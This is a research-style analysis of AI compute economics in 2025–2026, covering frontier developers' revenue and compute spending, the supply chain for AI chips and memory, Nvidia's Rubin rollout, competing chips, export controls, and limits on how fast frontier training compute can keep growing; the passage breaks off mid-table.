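The link between model capability and revenue looked very strong until the middle of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic's method of counting cloud sales gives higher figures than OpenAI's, but that cannot account for a fiftyfold rise.

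You and Bye offer two explanations for the revenue growth. Coding agents may have become useful enough in late 2025 to produce a single burst of growth, much as ChatGPT did when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. Or each improvement in the models may open new uses, and revenue could keep growing quickly for as long as the models improve. If revenue tripled every year, the two companies would reach the size of the world economy in about six years, so growth must eventually slow unless the economy changes radically.

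Anthropic's growth has already slowed somewhat. Its revenue rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then about 47% in the third. Large customers such as Meta and Microsoft have been steering staff towards in-house tools, and many companies have limited what engineers may spend on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). But a chip shortage may explain part of the slowdown, because customers still wanted more than Anthropic could supply in the third quarter.

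In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent 251% of its sales on compute, and investors covered the difference. Compute spending had fallen to 48% of sales by the second quarter of 2026. It rose to nearly 60% in the third quarter, when compute and infrastructure expenses reached $10 billion on revenue of about $17 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The $10 billion was more than Anthropic had spent in the first six months of the year.

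Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). When demand exceeded what it had booked, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. If all of that fell within the third quarter, these purchases account for the entire increase over the second quarter.

A developer that orders chips so far ahead is counting on future revenue to pay for them. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to compute and infrastructure, of which $70 billion is due within a year. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It can cancel some contracts, notably a rental from SpaceXAI that costs about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, but it cannot easily leave most of the others. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher and cofounder of Epoch AI, told Scientific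 American that a developer wants exactly as much capacity as it will need but cannot forecast the amount.

Developers also want more chips because a shortage limits the revenue they can earn from their models. Anthropic's filing describes "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". This reason to buy chips does not depend on scaling laws. If larger training runs stopped improving models, developers would still need chips to serve the models they have, although they would not need to keep increasing the number for each new training run.

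### Whether efficiency lowers demand

Nvidia's market value fell by 17%, or nearly $600 billion, on 27 January 2025, after investors took notice of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V3 model performed close to the best American models, and the company estimated in its technical report that training had cost about $5.6 million. Investors reasoned that if good models were that cheap to train, developers would need far fewer GPUs.

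DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million figure for V3 covered only the final training run, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, and excluded earlier research and experiments. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's research budget as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the research bill behind V3 was roughly $25 million to $58 million. That is still small by American standards, so the investors were right that DeepSeek had achieved a lot with little money.

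Their inference about demand needed one more assumption. The number of chips required for inference is

chips = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ useful FLOP/s per chip

Halving the FLOP per token halves the number of chips needed only if people use the same number of tokens. If tokens become cheaper and people use more than twice as many, the number of chips needed goes up. Similarly, a developer that learns to train a given model for half the cost can spend the savings on training a better one.

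After January 2025, chip purchases rose. Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for the year to $85 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled during 2025, and that 2.7 times as much was installed that year as in 2024. Some of those chips must have been ordered before the market fell, so spending in 2026 is a better test of demand after the fall. The largest cloud companies raised capital spending by about 70% in 2025, and their guidance for 2026 implied similar growth.

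Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 to $2.08, while its quarterly compute spending grew about sixfold, from $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion. In September 2026, it released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. It still kept adding to its purchase commitments, which had grown from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion. Anthropic knows its own efficiency gains better than any outsider does, and it plainly does not expect them to reduce the number of chips it needs.

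The market for GPUs has grown since January 2025, when investors acted on the prediction that efficiency would soon shrink it. DeepSeek's efficiency may not have caused the growth. Developers might have bought even more chips without it, and demand from coding agents would probably have risen anyway. Efficiency could still shrink the market once people have as much AI output as they want, or if small models become good enough for most work.

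### Demand for tokens and the compute crunch

In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude were using up limits meant to last five hours within 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster at peak hours, and blocked some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as weekly use of its coding tool, Codex, reached four million developers. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes these events as signs of a "compute crunch", in which demand for AI grows faster than companies can build the data centers to meet it.

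Flat-rate subscriptions make the problem worse. Heim pointed out that a heavy user of an ordinary internet service costs the provider little more than a light one, while someone who uses AI ten times as much costs about ten times as much. He expected prices to rise eventually, but thought companies preferred to ration use for now.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to measure the gap by estimating how many tokens the world's Blackwell GPUs could produce if all of them served Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at 35 tokens a second or more for each user. About 3.4 million of these GPUs had been sold by the end of 2025. The paper calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for reading memory, then corrected the result against 111 measured runs on real hardware, in which chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth.

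| Tokens in each request | Capacity (output tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 20 billion |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million |

Token use has grown about 10× a year, both at Google and across all providers, while Epoch AI expects capacity to grow about 3.4× a year. At these rates, demand is catching up with capacity, and the ratio between them nearly triples each year. Coding agents make the longest requests, and the same GPUs produce one-fortieth as many output tokens on those as on short requests.

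Demand is growing faster than capacity, but current use appears to be well below it. One estimate puts worldwide use at about 5 billion tokens a second. If that count includes input tokens, as Google's almost certainly does, and requests are short, the world was producing about 560 million output tokens a second, one thirty-sixth of what the Blackwells could supply. Even if every request were of the longest kind, use would be about one-thirteenth of capacity. At the growth rates above, demand would take two to three years to catch up with capacity.

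Several things shorten that time. Developers use half or more of their chips for research, frontier models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and a company needs enough chips for its busiest hour. Use could also jump. About 14 million software engineers used AI daily in 2025, and if each produced as many tokens as Epoch AI infers from figures for Meta and Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest requests, the Blackwells could not serve most of that range. The top of the range comes from a spending limit at Apple, though, so engineers' actual use may be lower.

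Epoch AI's growth figures also count all tokens equally, whether they come from a small model writing a search summary or a frontier model that uses many times the computation per token. Demand for frontier models could therefore be growing faster or slower than 10× a year.

The 2026 shortage is best explained as a shortage at particular companies. Anthropic ran out of capacity because it had booked too little for its growth. Heim noted that OpenAI had more compute, which let it offer more usage per dollar. Chips elsewhere were in use for other work or committed under long contracts, so a developer that needed them quickly had to pay more, which helped push up rental prices.

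### Who uses the world's AI chips

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used about 20 to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, which inferred OpenAI's chip count from its disclosed power capacity and Anthropic's from an OpenAI memo about its rival.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
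| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | – |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If chips start running a quarter after they are sold, 16 million were running and the three companies had 22% of them. If the delay is two quarters, 12 million were running and their share was 30%. Adding the DeepMind and Meta laboratories brings the share to between about 40% and half. The figures for those two laboratories are the least certain in the table, because neither parent company reports how it divides its chips.

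Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, and allocated about half of its share to its cloud business, which serves customers who rent chips and businesses that pay for Google's Gemini models. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute and used around half of its share to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on its services. These recommendation systems are large neural networks, and they support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year.

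Epoch AI has no full account of who uses the rest. Likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open models such as DeepSeek's, and teams that build models for video, biology or robotics. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could add about five percentage points to the frontier developers' share.

Frontier developers' share of the world's AI computing power has been rising. OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to outgrow the rest of the industry again in 2026, though they cannot do so indefinitely. Some of Anthropic's growth has come from xAI, a competing frontier developer,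 which agreed in 2026 to rent it all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

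## Who makes AI chips and what limits the supply

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others design these chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates almost all of them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they use. The number of chips can therefore grow only as fast as the slowest of these manufacturers expands, and any further growth in computing power has to come from better designs.

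### From a design to a working chip

Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Engineers specify the circuit, and software turns their description into a physical layout for a specific TSMC process. They then simulate the chip at length, because they cannot correct it once TSMC has made it. Google deployed the second, third and fourth generations of its own chip, the TPU, 27, 15 and 15 months after their respective predecessors. Design time limits how soon a better chip can arrive, but hiring more designers does not relieve a shortage of the current one.

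TSMC makes the chips on wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm across. It coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light and etches the pattern into the material below. It repeats this for each layer, over hundreds of steps. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A finished wafer holds several dozen of the largest dies.

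HBM makers ship memory stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the processor dies in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), mounts the dies and memory side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring.

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its data on chip components, researchers estimate how much of each component the world produces. For wafers they divide TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer. Revenue of $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, at about $20,000 each, comes to 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis counted 385,000 for the same quarter. For packaging they draw a straight line between analysts' year-end figures, and for HBM they rely on the memory makers' revenue. Adding up the quarters gives these totals:

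| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers at 3 and 5 nm | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 1.5× |
| HBM, by value | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9× |
| CoWoS packaging, average wafers a month | 26,000 | 54,000 | 2.1× |

New computing power grew 2.7× over the same year, faster than any of the components. The switch from Hopper to Blackwell explains part of the difference. AI chip designers can also increase their wafer use faster than the total supply grows by taking wafers that would have gone into phone chips, which are made with the same TSMC processes. They can't do the same with packaging or HBM, because AI chips already use the large majority of both.

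After packaging, manufacturers build the chips into servers and racks. This step expands quickly because it needs only ordinary factories and many companies can do it. NVIDIA says the supply chain for its Rubin racks includes more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries. In August 2025, its suppliers were building about 1,000 GB300 racks a week, according to Wccftech.

The racks then need a building with power and cooling. Nvidia is trying to shorten this step with shipping containers that hold seven Rubin racks, already wired and plumbed. Nvidia says the containers cut deployment from about six months to as little as 14 days (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). That applies only where the site is ready. Seven racks draw 1.3 to 1.6 MW, based on the 190 to 230 kW per rack in AI Central's *Some Assembly Required*, and the site still has to supply that power.

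### Which step held production back

Wafers, packaging and HBM have all been scarce since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the same data. Packaging was probably the scarcest in 2023. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 35,000 to 40,000 a year later. A company is unlikely to multiply its capacity by about 2.6 in a year unless customers are waiting for it.

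Epoch AI judged that by late 2025 HBM was "perhaps the most binding constraint". That December, a Micron executive said he had not seen such a gap between demand and supply in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI estimated the chance that the four largest designers needed more than the world produced in 2025 at about 5% for HBM and close to zero for packaging. HBM was therefore closer to running out, but the four designers probably did not use up either. Other buyers took the rest, and some were stockpiling. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM went to buyers outside the four, which fits reports that Chinese companies were buying ahead of American export controls.

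On its November 2025 earnings call, Nvidia cited power, financing, memory and foundry capacity as constraints, according to a summary by VectorShift. The main constraint varied by customer, since a cloud company with an empty building would be waiting for chips, while one without a grid connection would be waiting for power.

Memory was most likely still the main limit in 2026, judging by Nvidia's commitments to suppliers, which rose from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed the latest rise mainly to multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). About $203 billion of the total falls in its next financial year, or $51 billion a quarter. Nvidia's products cost it about $29 billion in the quarter to October, so its orders for next year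 are already 1.7 times its current product costs. Some of the increase will pay for higher memory prices rather than more chips.

Nvidia agreed to spend nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and billions more with its rival SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). It also arranged for Kinsus, which makes the substrates for chip packages, to expand the capacity reserved for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current size.

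Growth in TSMC's packaging capacity has slowed each year. Analysts expect capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 65,000 to 75,000 a year earlier. Average capacity in 2026 would then be 1.6 times that of 2025. If computing power sold grows 2.5× in 2026, computing power per packaged wafer has to rise about 1.6×, compared with 1.3× in 2025. Supply growth would then come about equally from more packaging and better chips, whereas in 2025 nearly three quarters of it came from more packaging.

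### Sales and the installed stock

Josh You reports the 2.5× growth rate, measured in H100e sold per quarter, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. According to Epoch AI, the rate was roughly 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the new H100 after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The data also end before Nvidia recorded any Rubin sales, so a pause between chip generations could look like a slowdown.

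Epoch AI's earlier reports gave a growth rate of 3.3× a year. That figure, from January 2026, measures growth since 2022 in the total computing power available, rather than in the new chips added each quarter. Unlike the newer figure, it also includes the surge of 2023.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia, which go back furthest, show the difference between the two measures. The table adds up these estimates for each type of Nvidia chip.

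| Quarter | Sold in the quarter (H100e) | Growth in a year | Sold since the start of 2022 (H100e) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 | – | 269,000 | – |
| Q3 2023 | 343,000 | 4.6× | 915,000 | 4.8× |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 | 5.8× | 1,365,000 | 5.1× |
| Q3 2024 | 832,000 | 2.4× | 3,451,000 | 3.8× |

By the third quarter of 2024, sales were growing 2.4× a year, while the cumulative total was growing 3.8×. The total grew faster because it had been small a year earlier, so even slower-growing sales were large relative to it. Its early growth is somewhat exaggerated because Epoch AI leaves out chips sold before 2022.

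If sales keep growing by the same factor g every year, the stock eventually grows by g as well, and

share of the stock sold in the past year = 1 − 1/g

At a growth rate of 2.5× a year, 60% of the total stock of AI computing power is less than a year old. Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew only slightly faster than sales in 2025, and that the two were growing at about the same rate by mid-2026. "Chip supply" can mean either one, so a reader comparing it with the growth of training compute should check which a figure describes, though the difference hardly mattered by 2026.

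The stock also differs slightly from the chips in use, because Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, before data centers install them, and does not subtract retired chips. Retirements make little difference while sales grow 2.5× a year, because chips more than four years old then make up under 3% of the total computing power. Most of the estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, because it reports the most, and least reliable for Amazon.

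### How Rubin entered the supply

In January 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced that Rubin was in production, and he repeated this in March and later at a trade show in Taiwan, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026). In August, Nvidia shipped the first racks that customers paid for, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Some delay is normal, since TSMC finishes a chip's wafers about ten weeks before the sale, by Epoch AI's estimate, and packaging starts about eight weeks before it. But the January announcement came about seven months before any revenue, so "in production" is a poor guide to when a developer can train on a new chip.

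Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October, which Nvidia called the fastest start of any product in its history. On 1 December Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-center computing business, said the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. That is at least 72,000 GPUs a month, or about 630,000 H100e at 8-bit precision.

The two figures roughly agree. AI Central quotes analysts who put the price of a rack at $7 million or more. At $7 million each, $20 billion buys about 2,900 racks, or around 1,000 a month from August to October. Either shipments had not grown much by December, or "more than 1,000" was a cautious figure.

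The record is less impressive in racks than in dollars. In August 2025, Nvidia's suppliers built about 1,000 GB300 racks a week, about four times the rate of 1,000 Rubin racks a month. Each Rubin GPU does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a GB300 GPU, so the Rubin racks would provide about 80% as much computing power per month. GB300 production was easier to start because it used the same rack as the GB200 and factories could switch over without stopping, while nearly every part of Rubin is new.

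Each Rubin GPU carries eight 36 GB stacks of HBM4, for a total of 288 GB, the same as each GPU in the GB300. A 72-GPU rack therefore needs 576 stacks, and building 1,000 racks a month takes 576,000 stacks a month. Samsung began selling HBM4 for Rubin early in 2026, which gave Nvidia another large supplier in a market that SK Hynix had led.

Rubin uses scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more efficiently than the GB300. It needs about 33 GB for each H100-equivalent of computing power, while the GB300 needs about 115 GB. If HBM sets the limit, the same amount of it supports about 3.5 times as much computing power in Rubins as in GB300s. The real gain will be smaller because Rubin's HBM4 is harder to make than the older type in the GB300, and it will be smaller still for serving agents.

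Wafers for Rubin's GPUs are a smaller concern. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of this size. If half are faulty, the 144,000 dies in 1,000 racks take about 4,800 wafers. Building 1,000 racks a month would then take 14,400 wafers a quarter, around 3% of the world's 3 nm wafer output in the last quarter of 2025. Rubin's other chips need wafers too, and rival designers and phone makers want the same ones.

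New GPUs also need data-center capacity. At the 4.4 kW of site power per GPU estimated earlier, a month's shipments need a little over 300 MW. A year of shipments at that rate would need nearly 4 GW for Rubin alone.

### Does the growth depend on GPUs?

Nvidia's chips made up about half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and just over two thirds of the computing power in use. Google comes second with its TPUs. It designs the overall architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a physical chip and places the orders with TSMC.

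Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That was 65% more chips than in the second quarter and twice the computing power. The average TPU was equivalent to 2.5 H100s (2.5 H100e), matching a GB300 in peak 8-bit speed. Chipmakers sold roughly 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5× a year, they sold about 8 million in the third quarter of 2026, and TPUs were a quarter of that. TPUs have probably gained ground on Nvidia since the end of 2025, but Nvidia's first Rubin sales fall partly outside the third quarter, and one strong quarter could reflect the timing of deliveries.

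*Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had probably deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. The paper counts about 1.3 million at two Amazon campuses that serve Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, and infers that these are around half of the total. Amazon's reported revenue from renting out Trainium2 more than doubled in the quarter after the campuses opened, which supports the estimate. The middle estimate of 2.5 million chips is equivalent to about 1.65 million H100e, or 8% of the world's stock.

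Developers have trained frontier models without GPUs. Google, for example, trained Gemini 2.5 on its TPUs. Anthropic almost certainly trained some of its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, given how many Amazon installed for it, but it also rents Nvidia GPUs and has not said which chips it used for each model. Anthropic has also ordered at least a million TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis. The newsletter AI Central reports that a Chinese laboratory pretrained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2026 without Western suppliers, but a single newsletter is weak evidence.

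Growth in training compute depends far more on TSMC and the memory makers than on GPUs in particular. Google and Amazon need these suppliers' output as much as Nvidia does, so a developer that moves from GPUs to TPUs still competes for the same packaging and high-bandwidth memory. If Nvidia sold fewer chips, other companies could eventually use the components it gave up, but they would first have to design and test chips that use them.

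Omdia, a market research firm, expects custom chips such as TPUs to outsell GPUs in units as soon as 2028, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner*. Anthropic has signed five-year leases worth $161 billion for Broadcom equipment. Anthropic accounts for about half of the 32 GW of computing hardware that Broadcom expects to sell by early 2028. Broadcom has begun shipping the first chip that OpenAI designed for itself, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Nvidia's business is still much larger. Broadcom expects $58 billion of revenue from AI chips in all of 2026, while Nvidia's data-center division took in $107.6 billion in a single quarter.

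### Why buyers stay with Nvidia

For a long time, most companies that wanted to own AI chips had to buy them from Nvidia or from AMD, whose sales are much smaller. Google reserved its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers, and began selling them to outside companies only in 2026. Anthropic was the only large outside user of Amazon's Trainium2. Meta and Microsoft have their own chip programs but make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI.

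Software also helps Nvidia keep its lead. Most researchers learned to write programs for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia keeps making those programs faster, with a 27% gain on DeepSeek-V3 in three months of 2026. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips named in AI research papers, found that rivals were gaining but had not displaced Nvidia. Cloud companies have to stock the chips their customers know how to use, which helps explain why Google Cloud already runs Nvidia's Rubin racks even though it offers a competing chip.

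Nvidia also helps its customers pay by guaranteeing up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, Observer reported. As much as $105 billion of that relates to one campus in Ohio where OpenAI plans to lease space for Nvidia hardware. A further $32 billion of agreements depends on specialist AI cloud companies finding finance and getting their equipment running. Nvidia had paid nothing on the guarantees by late October, but if rents for AI chips fell sharply, it could lose money on them and lose sales at the same time.

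Large buyers can benefit from alternatives to Nvidia's chips without switching. SemiAnalysis argues that TPUs are cheap enough to benefit a customer "even before turning one on", presumably because Nvidia has to offer better terms to anyone who could switch. Buyers have less of this leverage while every chipmaker is sold out. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% as it ships more Rubin chips, which is still too high to suggest a price war.

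### Export controls and Huawei

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions for the Chinese market, and the US government barred the first of these, the A800 and H800, a year later. It extended the rules to the H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. Nvidia still shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026, but it assumes no such sales in its next forecast. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle figure of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. Malaysia is one likely route, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion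 of server exports to China.

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to foreign chips. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced about 800,000 of them in 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, or roughly 4% of the computing power that chipmakers sold worldwide that year. The US government estimated 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Huawei had relied on TSMC for processor dies and on foreign suppliers for HBM until the United States tightened its controls on both. These component controls may therefore limit China more than the ban on finished chips, since Chinese buyers can smuggle finished chips more easily than Huawei can replace TSMC. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips.

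### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from these companies, so how fast a developer can grow depends partly on how the companies divide their chips between customers and their own products.

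The concentration of AI chips among the largest cloud companies may have peaked. These companies bought 56% of Nvidia's data-center products in the quarter to October 2026, down from about 69% a year earlier. Their purchases rose 71%, while purchases by other customers, mainly specialist AI clouds and industrial companies, nearly tripled. Google's and Amazon's own chips increase the concentration, because the two companies keep most of them in their own data centers.

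## Can training compute keep outgrowing the chip supply?

Frontier training compute has grown about twice as fast as the supply of chips that provides it. The argument that this cannot last has five premises:

1. The compute used for frontier training runs grows about 5× a year.
2. The computing power of the AI chips sold grows about 2.5× a year.
3. Only three things can fill the gap: longer runs, a larger share of the world's chips for frontier developers, and a larger share of a developer's chips for a single run.
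4. Each of these has a ceiling.
5. Chip supply could grow much faster only with spending that the economy may not bear.

If all five hold, training compute must eventually slow to the pace of supply. Josh You of Epoch AI made a version of the argument in May 2026, about all the compute that frontier developers use rather than training alone. The quantities involved fit into one identity:

chips in the run = chips running worldwide × developer's share × share of the developer's chips in the run

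About 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 11% of them and used about 14% of its own, or 250,000, to pretrain GPT-6 Astra. Supply is growing 2.5× a year, so for training compute to keep growing 5× a year, the product of those two shares and the length of the run must double every year.

### How large the gap is

Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025, but the available estimates suggest that growth has already slowed. Between the releases of GPT-4 and Astra, the compute used in OpenAI's largest training run grew 3.4× a year, based on the middle estimate for Astra (2.6× to 4.2× based on the low and high estimates). A rival may have done a larger run without disclosing it. If the recent pace is 3.4×, the shares and run length need to grow only 1.4× a year to sustain it.

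The supply figure is an average over a short period. Chip sales grew faster than training compute in 2023, so the gap is only about three years old. Sales could speed up again as Rubin replaces Blackwell.

The third premise also leaves out two ways to get more arithmetic from the same chips. Raising utilization from a third of peak to 45% would multiply output by about 1.4, and training in 4-bit instead of 8-bit would probably multiply it by about 1.5. Together these would cover the gap for a little over a year, but a developer could get each gain only once.

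### How long a run can sensibly last

A developer who starts a training run today commits to today's chips and methods, while one who waits gets better ones. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by date T. Price-performance starts at H₀ and grows at a continuous rate of g a year. If the developer buys the chips and starts at time S, then

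FLOP by the deadline = budget × H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting a little later makes the chips better in proportion to g and shortens the run in proportion to 1 ÷ (T − S). The total is largest when the two effects cancel, at

T − S = 1/g

The GPU price-performance trend the researchers used, a doubling every 2.46 years, gives g = 0.281 and a best run length of 3.6 years. Improving algorithms are another reason to wait, because a run mostly keeps the algorithms it started with. A growing budget is also a reason to wait, unless the developer can add new chips during the run. Each reason adds its own growth rate to g.

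| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| The same, with new chips added during the run | – | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and algorithms, newer estimates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

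The last row is a later update by Epoch AI, which put algorithmic progress at 3× a year and hardware progress at 1.35× a year. Its interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2× to 6× a year. Frontier runs have been getting about 1.4× longer each year, and at that pace they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

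The 10.2-month figure comes from an equation that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, still using the older growth rates. With the newer rates, and with budgets growing 3.5× a year, the equation gives about 6.5 months.

The formula also explains why developers stop well short of the limit. A run that lasts x times the best length gets x × e^(1−x) of the best possible result, so half the length still gets 82% and twice the length gets 74%. Astra's 105 days, against a best length of 8.6 months, would have got 73%. OpenAI gave up about a quarter of the best possible result, but it tied up its chips for well under half as long and could sell the model sooner.

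Sevilla and colleagues assumed that the developer buys its chips. A developer that rents a small part of a large cloud should wait longer and then train briefly on many more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent, but mostly under contracts that last for years, so their position is closer to an owner's.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a simpler limit of one year per training run. It estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows 4.8× a year, while the compute their clusters could supply in a full year of running grows 3.2×. If both trends continue, they meet in March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the clusters' capacity. Allowing three-year runs moves this date to 2031.

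The 3.2× estimate is based on 19 models and has an interval of 2.3 to 4.3×. In the same analysis, growth in the computing power behind frontier runs is about 2.4× a year, near the bottom of that interval. The faster the true growth rate within the interval, the sharper the slowdown after the limit would be.

Both projections assume that runs keep getting longer until they reach the limit. The longest estimate for Astra barely supports this assumption, and the others contradict it. Most of the room to lengthen runs therefore remains unused. Stretching a run from 105 days to 8.6 months would multiply its compute by 2.5, enough to cover 16 months of a gap that doubles every year.

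### How much of the world's compute one run can take

You's illustration of the limit on shares starts with OpenAI and Anthropic together holding 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third annually:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. It would pass 100% before the end of the sixth year.

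The world's stock has since grown more slowly than in the example, at about 2.6× a year by mid-2026. If it grew 2.5× a year and the leaders' stock still grew 4×, the leaders' share would double in a year and a half and reach 80% in three years. The leaders may not keep up that pace. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and each dollar buys somewhat more computation every year. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5× a year from 1.9 GW in late 2025. If chips also did about 1.4 times as much computation per watt each year, OpenAI's computing power would grow 3.5× a year.

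You adds that much of the remaining compute is under long-term contract, so the leaders may have to pay heavily to get it. But until that compute runs out, they can grow quickly even if chip production grows no faster than it does now.

The other share, the part of its own chips that a developer puts into one run, is limited by the chips' other uses. Customers' demand for tokens is growing faster than capacity, and experiments take most of the research budget. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) allowed for as much as 80% at the start of a large run. Vladimir Nesov's forecasts assume roughly a quarter to a third.

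The table combines the three kinds of headroom, starting from Astra's pretraining. The ceilings are judgements, and the cautious length comes from the six-and-a-half-month result above.

| | Astra's pretraining | Cautious ceiling | Generous ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of the world's running chips | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of the developer's chips in the run | 14% | 25% | 80% |
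| Length of the run | 105 days | 6.5 months | 12 months |
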